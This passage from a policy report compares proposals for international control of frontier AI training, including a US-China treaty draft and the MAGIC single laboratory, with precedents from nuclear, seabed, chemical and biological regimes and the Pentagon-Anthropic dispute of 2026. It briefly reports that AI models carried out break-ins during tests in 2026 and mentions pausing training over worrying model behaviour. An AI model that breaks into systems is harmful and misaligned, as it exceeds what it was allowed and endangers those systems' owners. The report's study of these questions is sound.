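| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The last rule is mainly for models that companies trained before the agreement. Many are free to download, so no treaty could remove them from circulation, but governments could still stop people from substantially improving them.

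Anyone could keep computing power equal to 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, without declaring it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, register it and place it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The chip limit is meant to support the training limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could do 10²² FLOP of training in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Large data centres could remain in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

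The draft also restricts research on ways to greatly improve the training of general-purpose models or reduce the computing they need, on methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. A technical body would classify this research as "controlled", which governments must monitor, or "banned", which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general capabilities.

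Without the research ban, the training limits would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report training it.

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add others. It would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. Other governments could join some of its discussions by invitation but would have no vote. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would propose detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Its director-general could change the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but after thirty days the change would need the Council's approval.

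If one government suspects another of breaking the rules, it can demand an explanation within five days and then go to the Council. The Council may order more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, under the draft, any member may act alone against a country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined. Permitted measures include computer sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres. Other members agree not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression. A member may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

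The consensus rule weakens these measures against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site, needs the Council's approval, so either country could block one on its own territory. Either could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Inspectors would still have access to declared facilities, and both governments would keep using their intelligence services to watch each other. But if one caught the other cheating and the Council could not agree, the only remedy left in the draft would be to act alone, which is a frightening prospect between two nuclear powers.

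Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to their plan, and that its thresholds are guesses. They accept that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that it could help authoritarian governments, but think the current race carries a greater risk of this. Because a full agreement is out of reach for now, they sketch a gradual route that starts with transparency between the two governments.

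Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that new capabilities or methods could change that. The draft concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to do much to advance superintelligence research themselves, an assumption that looks especially fragile. If models can advance that research, governments would also have to police what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive and might become impossible. A cap on training would also have done little about the break-ins of 2026, which existing models carried out during tests.

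### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that governments create one laboratory for advanced AI and prohibit everyone else from developing it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) They argue that testing a finished model may come too late, because a model could become dangerous during training. They therefore want constant oversight in one place, where staff can stop the training.

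People sometimes call plans for a joint laboratory a "CERN for AI", but CERN has no power to stop anyone from building another particle collider. Trager and colleagues point out that an AI laboratory on this model would not set standards for companies, monitor them or enforce anything. OpenAI and its competitors could carry on as before. MAGIC differs from this model because its members would outlaw competing projects.

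The authority's member countries would sign a treaty and order the cloud companies on their territory to block training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would check one another's enforcement. In the longer term, they would also have to track AI chips and deny them to countries that refused to join or broke the rules.

The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with its sensitive systems disconnected from outside networks. Its researchers would undergo strict background checks and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would first try to build safer models with the same abilities as existing ones, and would move on to more capable models only if they could prove these safe. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. According to *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, innovation could go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined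 it would be safe and beneficial.

Member countries would share the benefits, at first probably scientific results such as medical discoveries. All of them would have to enforce the ban, but only carefully selected experts would have access to the most advanced research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that openness and security conflict. They also concede that one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. They suggest a network of fewer than ten instead, though this would be less secure.

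The MAGIC proposal doesn't say who would sit on the board or how it would vote. It also doesn't address whether the ban is politically feasible or what laws would be needed to enforce it. These are large omissions. MAGIC would have a monopoly on the most powerful AI in the world, so whoever controlled the board would have enormous power. That makes its voting rule much more important than it would be for a body that only publishes standards.

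### One company under each regime

Suppose an American company called Tamarack wants to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the threshold. It plans to rent 10,000 H100s in a Texas data centre. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for smaller clusters, the run would take about twelve days.

| | Certification | Draft agreement | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An American regulator | The treaty prohibits the run, with narrow exceptions | The treaty prohibits the run |
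| What do inspectors see? | American officials see the company's plans; international officials check the American regulator | For a smaller run, American and Chinese inspectors see the code and data | The cloud company monitors the size of the run |
| Who holds the weights? | Tamarack | Tamarack, for a permitted model, but the technical body can request copies | MAGIC, for any model above the limit |
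| Where can Tamarack appeal? | American courts | Nowhere in the treaty system; only governments can raise disputes | The proposal describes no appeal |
| What can Washington do alone? | License the model, even at the risk of its certificate | Veto Council decisions, or withdraw and give up its large chip clusters | Ban large training runs at home before a treaty exists |

Under certification, Tamarack would tell the American regulator before training how it planned to build the model and what data and hardware it would use. The company or outside testers would assess the risks. The regulator could check that Tamarack used the declared hardware, and could require the company to protect the model's weights from theft. If the regulator refused a license, Tamarack could challenge the decision in court like any other applicant.

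International officials would not normally inspect Tamarack, although countries without the necessary expertise could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement because foreign inspectors could learn a company's technical secrets. Secrecy would still be a problem when the organisation set its standards. To decide whether 10²⁴ FLOP was still a sensible threshold, for example, it would need to know how efficient the latest training methods were. The American government could brief a few trusted officials, or recommend a new threshold without explaining why, but Trager and colleagues don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

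The regulator might also approve a model that fell short of the international standards. Tamarack could then train it, but the United States might lose its certificate. Losing it would hurt every American exporter of AI products, including those that had followed the standards, so Tamarack's competitors would have a good reason to complain to Washington.

Under the draft agreement, Tamarack could not train its model at all. Its good intentions would not matter, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. The technical body can make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars if neither the United States nor China objects, but a general-purpose model would be unlikely to get one.

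Tamarack could shrink the run to 9 × 10²³ FLOP and apply again. It would have to go through the American government to report all its training code and give the technical body supervised access to all its data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would come to the data centre in Texas, and both would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and they could not take any data away. Once training began, the technical body could ask for copies of the model at any stage and pause the run if it saw worrying behaviour. Tamarack would keep the weights, and no other government would get access to the model without its permission.

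Under the draft, either inspector could refuse without giving a reason. If the Chinese inspector refused, Tamarack would have to persuade the American government to take up its case with the Executive Council, where China has a veto. An American court might hear a challenge to the implementing legislation, but it could not make the Chinese inspector sign. American inspectors would have the same power over a company in Hangzhou, though that might reassure the American government more than Tamarack.

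The draft would cover military projects, which certification exempts. It allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but inspectors would still need to establish that nobody was using those sites for prohibited training.

Under MAGIC, the cloud company would have to block Tamarack's run. This rule is less effective now that several developers have their own data centres and don't need to rent computing power. Governments would have to monitor those facilities as well. Tamarack could still develop smaller models and narrow tools, such as software that analyses medical images. Its best researchers might move to MAGIC, but they would have to promise not to work on similar projects after leaving.

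The United States would have the most freedom before it signed the MAGIC treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that it and a few other countries might begin with national bans and then base a treaty on them. The proposal does not explain what would happen to the ban or the laboratory if the United States later wanted to leave.

### Which of these would amount to UN control?

None of them would as written, and none of them needs the UN.

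Under certification, an American regulator would still decide what Tamarack could train, so this would not be UN control even if a UN agency issued the certificates. The international organisation would set standards and inspect governments (steps 2 and 4 on the six-step scale), and only the national regulator could issue licences. Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organisation should belong to the UN. The five countries with a Security Council veto largely agree about aviation and about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI conflict more. The organisation could instead be an independent non-profit, like the one that manages internet domain names, or a partnership between governments and private groups. It might not need a treaty, since countries could adopt the trade restrictions through their own laws.

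The draft agreement would give an international authority binding power over American companies. Medium-sized training runs would fall under step 5, and larger ones would be banned outright. The authority would be a coalition led by the United States and China, with only a small role for the UN. Members could ask the Security Council to act before resorting to force, and the draft relies on a broad reading of the self-defence clause in the UN Charter to justify attacks. Giving the same powers to a UN body would amount to UN control in the strict sense. If that body were the Security Council, the United States would keep its veto but share the privilege with four other countries instead of one.

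MAGIC requires a treaty, but the treaty could create an organisation outside the UN. Its powers would go beyond licensing, because no private company could get permission to train a model above the limit. Governments would own the laboratory but, unlike under the Baruch Plan for nuclear technology, they would not take over any existing company. If they put MAGIC under the UN, a UN body would control all training above the limit. Tamarack's shareholders would still own their company, but it could build only smaller models.

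## What happened when other industries and technologies were to be placed under international control?

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would have owned or managed every dangerous atomic plant in the world, including the American ones. It would have had more power over private industry than certification would give, and a wider reach than a cap on AI training. Governments later tried to put deep-sea mining under an international licensing body, and chemical plants and biological laboratories under international inspection. In Kosovo, the UN took charge of local companies itself. The American government accepted some of these arrangements and refused others, and its reasons give some idea of what it might accept for AI.

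### The American plan for atomic energy

American officials wrote their plan within months of the bombing of Hiroshima. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible, and a board of consultants worked out the details. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, led the board, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

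*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished in March 1946, rejects the first option its consultants considered, a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to check compliance. Peaceful atomic energy and bombs require mostly the same materials and plants, so an inspector who found a plant would have to guess what its owner meant to do with it. The consultants thought inspection alone could not solve this problem while countries remained rivals.

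The plan was to take the dangerous work away from countries and companies altogether. A treaty would create a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to control uranium mining, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. *The Baruch Plan*, Wu's 1972 study for Congress, explains the advantage. If only the Authority could own a uranium mine, anyone else who had one was breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the uranium. Scher and colleagues use the same reasoning in their draft treaty on AI, which bans large training runs regardless of the developer's intentions.

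In a letter accompanying the plan, officially titled *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee praised it for leaving as much freedom as possible to national and private research. Private companies could still have run research reactors and some power reactors under licence. To make this safe, the consultants counted on "denaturing", which meant contaminating atomic fuel so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Wu reports that 25 years later, nobody had shown this to be practical. An AI treaty with a FLOP limit relies on a similar assumption, that whatever stays below the limit will be safe.

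President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy", and he changed the plan in two important ways.

One change, made at the urging of American business, weakened the plan before negotiations began by dropping international ownership of mines. Representatives of mining companies sought Baruch out to argue against such ownership, and one executive told him it would upset wages and be very difficult to manage. John Hancock, a banker in Baruch's delegation, thought it would violate the rights of private enterprise. The version Baruch took to the UN let countries and companies keep their mines under the Authority's supervision, although the Authority would own the uranium and thorium that came out of them.

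Baruch's other change was to call for immediate penalties for countries that broke the rules, which no country would be able to veto. He proposed this in his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The offer was remarkable because the American administration had insisted on the veto a year earlier, when governments founded the UN, as it would not let anyone else order American troops into action.

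The United States itself proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under UN control in the strict sense. But American diplomats ran little risk of being outvoted in 1946, since ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which negotiated it, went on to support the American position. No American president could count on such a majority among today's 193 UN members.

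### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, made a counter-proposal five days after Baruch's speech. He wanted a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy theirs within three months. Governments would set up a system of control only after that. Since the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it would have had to give them up before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

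Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the process would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, so the Americans could have learned a valuable secret and then abandoned the agreement with their bombs intact. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made this criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

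Gromyko objected to nearly everything else. According to Wu, he called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. He said inspection was incompatible with sovereignty, and he refused to give up the veto.

The negotiators spent a great deal of time on the veto, perhaps needlessly. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it hardly mattered, because if the Soviet Union broke the treaty and vetoed its own punishment, other countries would still be free to respond, even by going to war. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the Authority could make some decisions about inspections by majority vote. Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain by not exploring this offer.

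On 30 December 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based largely on the American plan. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune account reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union later vetoed the plan in the Security Council. The General Assembly approved it by 40 votes to 6 in 1948, but its vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

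A less stubborn negotiator than Baruch would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the failure as "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because their army was too small to defend Europe without it. They also expected the Soviet Union to need many years to catch up. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

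Some of the obstacles to nuclear control would easily arise again with AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that compare AI with nuclear technology. One lesson they draw from the Baruch Plan is that a rival will reject a proposal that locks in another country's lead. China might see a limit on AI training as such a proposal if American companies already had the strongest models when it took effect. The dispute about who must reveal their secrets first would also return.

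Other parts of the atomic precedent don't apply to AI. The American government owned the atomic bomb project, so Truman could offer to hand it over without shareholders' approval. But private companies build most advanced AI, and their products are already in use around the world. In 1946 a few governments held the secrets of atomic energy, and its economic value was uncertain. People had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the dangers of AI may not be as visible before governments have to decide how to respond.

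### The atomic agency that governments did create

President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in December 1953, for an International Atomic Energy Agency. He still hoped it would help end the arms race. The Americans and the Soviets would hand over nuclear material until neither had enough to defeat the other in a surprise attack, and in time the agency would monitor a freeze on making more. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and that none of them looked likely to happen soon when it opened in 1957.

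The International Atomic Energy Agency's powers had to be acceptable to both sides of the Cold War and to countries that wanted nuclear technology for themselves. With Soviet support, India and other developing countries opposed its safeguards, the checks meant to keep civilian material out of weapons. They feared a world of nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*. Yet *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that all 82 countries at the founding conference supported the final text, and 70 signed it on 26 October 1956.

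The founders got this agreement by giving up most of the Baruch Plan's ambitions. The IAEA would not own the world's uranium or operate its dangerous plants. Its statute gave it the job of promoting peaceful atomic energy and ensuring, "so far as it is able", that nobody used its help for military purposes (International Information Programs, *International Atomic Energy Agency Fact Sheet*). It cannot stop or punish a country that builds a bomb (Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2024, in a review of a history of the agency). It can report a violation to the Security Council, where permanent members can veto any action.

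Inspectors gained a much larger role after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. The United States is exempt because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear-armed state. It volunteered to let the IAEA inspect its civilian facilities, but it can exclude any of direct national security significance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, argue that the two superpowers agreed to the treaty only when each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

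People who ask for an "IAEA for AI" often imagine something stronger than the IAEA. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's founders described an authority that could restrict the release of a model. The IAEA does not license nuclear reactors; national regulators do. Its safeguards are step 4 on the six-step scale. Under similar rules, an American AI company would face inspections but would not need the agency's permission for anything.

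### Mining the deep sea

The United States rejected an international licensing body that would also have had its own mining company. Much of the deep ocean floor lies beyond any country's jurisdiction, and some of it is covered with potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, declared these minerals the "common heritage of mankind". A mining company would need a contract from a new International Seabed Authority, a form of international licensing (step 5). The Authority would also have its own mining company, called the Enterprise.

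Private miners and governments would have had to help the Enterprise get started. Each company that wanted to mine would identify two areas of similar value, and the Authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If the Enterprise couldn't buy the mining technology it needed on the open market, the company would have to sell it the technology on fair commercial terms. Governments that joined the treaty would lend money for the Enterprise's first mine and guarantee its debts.

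President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He objected to the forced sale of technology, to limits on how much companies could mine from the seabed, and to a voting system that he thought gave the United States too little influence given its stake. A future conference could also have changed the mining rules and bound the United States without its consent. In April 1982 the American delegation had voted against the convention, joined only by Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. Britain and West Germany had objections too and did not sign. Reagan accepted most of the treaty's other rules, such as those on navigation.

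In response to these objections, governments adopted an agreement in 1994 that removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. The Enterprise would begin with joint ventures instead of mining on its own. The United States would have a guaranteed seat on the Authority's 36-member council if it joined. A majority within any of several groups of countries, such as the main consumers of minerals or the main investors in mining, could block a council decision. President Bill Clinton signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention.

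The Senate has never voted on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its foreign relations committee approved the treaty in 2004 and 2007, and the navy wanted the United States to join, as did the oil industry and other large businesses. But in 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to deny the treaty the two-thirds majority it needed. Opponents disliked paying royalties to an international body and saw membership as a loss of sovereignty. An AI treaty could therefore fail in the Senate even if the president, the armed forces and the affected industry supported it.

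The Enterprise, the International Seabed Authority's own mining company, has never mined anything. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 law, which Congress passed before the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was finished. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. The Authority objected that no country may authorise such mining on its own, but the United States isn't a member and does not accept this restriction.

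Seabed miners need an international licence more than AI companies do. The international seabed belongs to no country, so a miner wants other governments to recognise its claim before it spends billions of dollars there, and the International Seabed Authority can offer that recognition. Anthropic already has the right to build models in California under American law, and an international licence would add little unless other countries required one to sell there. The closer parallel to AI is the demand that miners share technology with the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. Reagan objected to that demand, and a joint international laboratory that could make American companies hand over their training methods would probably face the same objection.

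### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The United States let international inspectors into private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It also covers ordinary industry because many useful chemicals can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and dyes, but also mustard gas. Companies that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals must declare them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons may send inspectors to check the declarations.

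The main American chemical trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had advised the negotiators for years, and its members had hosted trial inspections, which helped the industry shape rules it could accept. They also had a commercial reason to support the convention, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The association warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales each year if the United States did not join. Defence officials had less to lose than in earlier years, because Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its chemical weapons.

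Opponents, led by Senator Jesse Helms, argued that dictators would cheat while foreign inspectors stole American trade secrets. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 but attached 28 conditions. In 1998, Congress passed implementing legislation, which governs inspections of American plants.

American officials accompany the inspectors throughout the visit. If the company refuses to let them in, the government must ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant, which they can get by showing that they chose the site under a reasonable and neutral plan. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The company can cover equipment or limit access to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Information the company provides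 is exempt from freedom of information requests. If an inspector reveals a trade secret and causes a loss, the company can seek compensation from the American government.

Congress also made some exceptions that favored the United States at the treaty's expense. The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. One of the Senate's conditions prevents inspectors from taking samples abroad for analysis. Critics warned that other countries could copy these exceptions and use them to hide violations. Challenge inspections are the strongest part of the system, but nobody knows how well they would work, because no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

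The arrangement shows that companies can admit foreign inspectors and still protect trade secrets, at least for chemicals. Inspectors had no power to approve ordinary chemical production, so companies largely kept control of their commercial decisions. Inspectors in an AI data centre could work under similar rules if they only needed to count chips or check how long a training run had lasted, but they would have more trouble if they had to read the code. A chemical company can often conceal a secret process and still show that it isn't making mustard gas, but in AI the secret may be exactly what inspectors need to see.

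### Why the United States refused the same for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol to fill this gap. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, which would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Some of these sites would have been chosen at random for visits. A country that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation.

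The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, said the draft would not make countries more confident that others were obeying the ban, but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had strongly opposed random visits to their plants. The government also worried about its biodefence programme, in which scientists study dangerous germs to prepare defences against an attack. European governments wanted to keep negotiating from the draft, but the talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

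A serious technical argument supported the refusal. A militarily useful stock of mustard gas takes tonnes of chemicals, which a country must make and store somewhere. But a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large quantity in ordinary equipment within days, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. An inspector who finds nothing at a vaccine plant has therefore learned less than one who finds nothing at a chemical plant. Inspecting the vaccine plant may also reveal more valuable information, because a microbe and the process for growing it can be a drug company's most important secrets.

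Supporters of the protocol replied that its declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and harder to organise, which was better than having no checks, and that it was never meant to catch every cheat. The American government did not propose a stronger inspection system. It preferred national laws, export controls and voluntary cooperation, which seems very similar to its position on AI in 2026.

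AI has something in common with both industries. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips. Inspectors can find the data centre, as they can a chemical plant, and count the chips. The finished weights are more like a bacterial culture, because someone can copy them quickly and keep the copies almost anywhere. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) disputes the nuclear comparison because atomic bombs are costly and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. An authority could therefore borrow much from the chemical treaty if it only wanted to limit large training runs, but it would meet the objections that defeated the biological protocol if it wanted to know what every company does with its finished models.

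### When the UN was in charge of companies

Kosovo is a rare example of the UN controlling companies directly. NATO bombing forced Serbian troops out of the territory in June 1999, and the Security Council placed it under a temporary UN administration. The United States voted for this, and China abstained. The administration's first regulation gave it all legislative and executive power, along with control of Yugoslav and Serbian state property. It became responsible for the power company, the railways, the airport and about 500 "socially owned" enterprises. Social ownership was a Yugoslav system in which a business belonged, in theory, to society as a whole and its workers ran it.

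The UN mission in Kosovo could act quickly when a factory was dangerous. In August 2000, NATO-led troops took over a smelter at Zvečan that was polluting the area with lead, and the mission stopped production. It could do this without negotiating with another government or waiting for a company's consent, a power no international body has had over an American factory.

Running the businesses well was much harder. Many had old equipment and had suffered years of neglect and war, so the UN was not entirely to blame for their poor condition. But power cuts continued for years, even after donors had spent large sums on the electricity system. One of the officials overseeing the power company stole several million dollars, and a German court sent him to prison in 2003.

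In 2002 the UN mission created the Kosovo Trust Agency to look after the socially owned enterprises and sell them. It wasn't clear whether the UN had the legal right to do this, because Serbia claimed an interest in much of the property. The agency suspended sales in the autumn of 2003, soon after they had begun, partly because its managers feared that former owners or creditors would sue them personally. It resumed sales only after revising its procedures. After Kosovo declared independence in 2008, a local agency took over the work.

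People had few places to take complaints about the UN mission, which governed Kosovo but had immunity in local courts. Kosovo's ombudsperson, who investigated abuses of power, argued in 2001 that this immunity was incompatible with basic human rights. A special court chamber later heard disputes about the Trust Agency, but people still had few places to take other complaints.

The UN could act in Kosovo because foreign troops already controlled the territory and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council blocked the mission. A UN takeover of OpenAI would be entirely different in legal terms, since American courts and police would still be operating in California. The practical problems in Kosovo are more relevant. Any authority that owned an AI laboratory, including a joint laboratory such as MAGIC, would need competent managers, clear ownership and a court in which people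 could challenge it.

### What the United States accepted and what it refused

The American government's choices in these cases were not simply for or against the UN.

| Arrangement | American decision | Effect on American companies or facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Proposed it | An international authority would own or manage dangerous atomic plants |
| IAEA, 1957 | Joined | Inspection of civilian nuclear sites that the government volunteers |
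| Seabed treaty, 1982 | Refused | International mining contracts and compulsory sales of technology |
| Revised seabed rules, 1994 | Signed, but the Senate never voted | International contracts, without the compulsory sales |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Joined | Inspection under American warrants, with protection for trade secrets |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Refused | Declarations and visits to laboratories and drug plants |
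| UN administration of Kosovo, 1999 | Voted for it | None |

When the United States accepted limits on its companies, it usually kept the final say over the places that mattered most to national security. In return, it got the IAEA's help in preventing other countries from building nuclear bombs, and the Chemical Weapons Convention protected American exports while other countries gave up weapons the United States had already decided to destroy.

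The United States refused international control when other countries could outvote it on rules for an American industry, or when inspectors might learn valuable secrets without providing much assurance about what other countries were doing. Industry influenced these decisions but didn't always get its way. Chemical companies helped persuade the Senate to accept inspection, but oil companies and other businesses could not persuade it to join the seabed treaty. The main exception is the Baruch Plan, in which the United States offered to give up far more than it ever has since. It made that offer when it had the only atomic bombs, and the plan let it keep them until the new system was working.

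An AI agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention seems the easiest for the US government to accept. American officials would escort the inspectors, a judge could review their access, and companies could claim compensation if their secrets leaked. But the trade restrictions that helped persuade the chemical industry would be hard to replicate. American chemical companies feared losing customers if their government stayed out of the convention, whereas OpenAI would have less to fear while other countries depend on American AI.

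## Why do defence officials and military suppliers object?

Defence officials have more to lose from controls on AI than they had from chemical weapons inspections. American forces use commercial models and want to use them more, so an authority with power over a frontier developer might also have power over the military. Opponents also argue that the United States could lose its lead over China under such controls, especially if China cheated, and that inspections could expose military secrets. They have made most of these arguments in disputes with American companies or about China, so applying them to the UN requires a further inference.

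### How much does the military depend on commercial AI?

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was first used in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, documents the agreement and both of these uses.

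OpenAI and xAI also have agreements with the Pentagon. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran, with humans making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Generals would dislike depending on a UN vote for AI models, just as they would for ammunition. If a UN body licensed the models and American commanders had built their planning around one of them, the body could refuse a licence for the next version, perhaps because China had voted against it.

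However, the danger would arrive more slowly than this comparison implies. The District Court found that Claude does not change by itself once it is on the military's systems, and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down remotely. An authority with power over Anthropic could not do so through the company either. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and the department has to install it in place of the old one. A hostile licensing decision would therefore leave American forces with an ageing model, which would be a serious problem over a few years but would not stop an operation halfway through.

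The argument from dependence works well against licensing and ownership (steps 5 and 6 on the six-step scale), but it is much weaker against common testing standards or incident reports, which give nobody the power to withhold a model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has already shown how it reacts when someone else tries to limit its use of AI, in that case an American company that wanted to keep only two limits.

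In autumn 2025, the department was preparing to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. According to the District Court, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It gave up most of its remaining restrictions, but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

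Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that required "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services. The strategy also held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the dispute. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

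Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. That label is usually for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei, according to Angelo (2026) in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

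Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws.

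The department set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that the company's leaders had said in a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

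### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the results conflict.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the company mean harm? | Yes | No |
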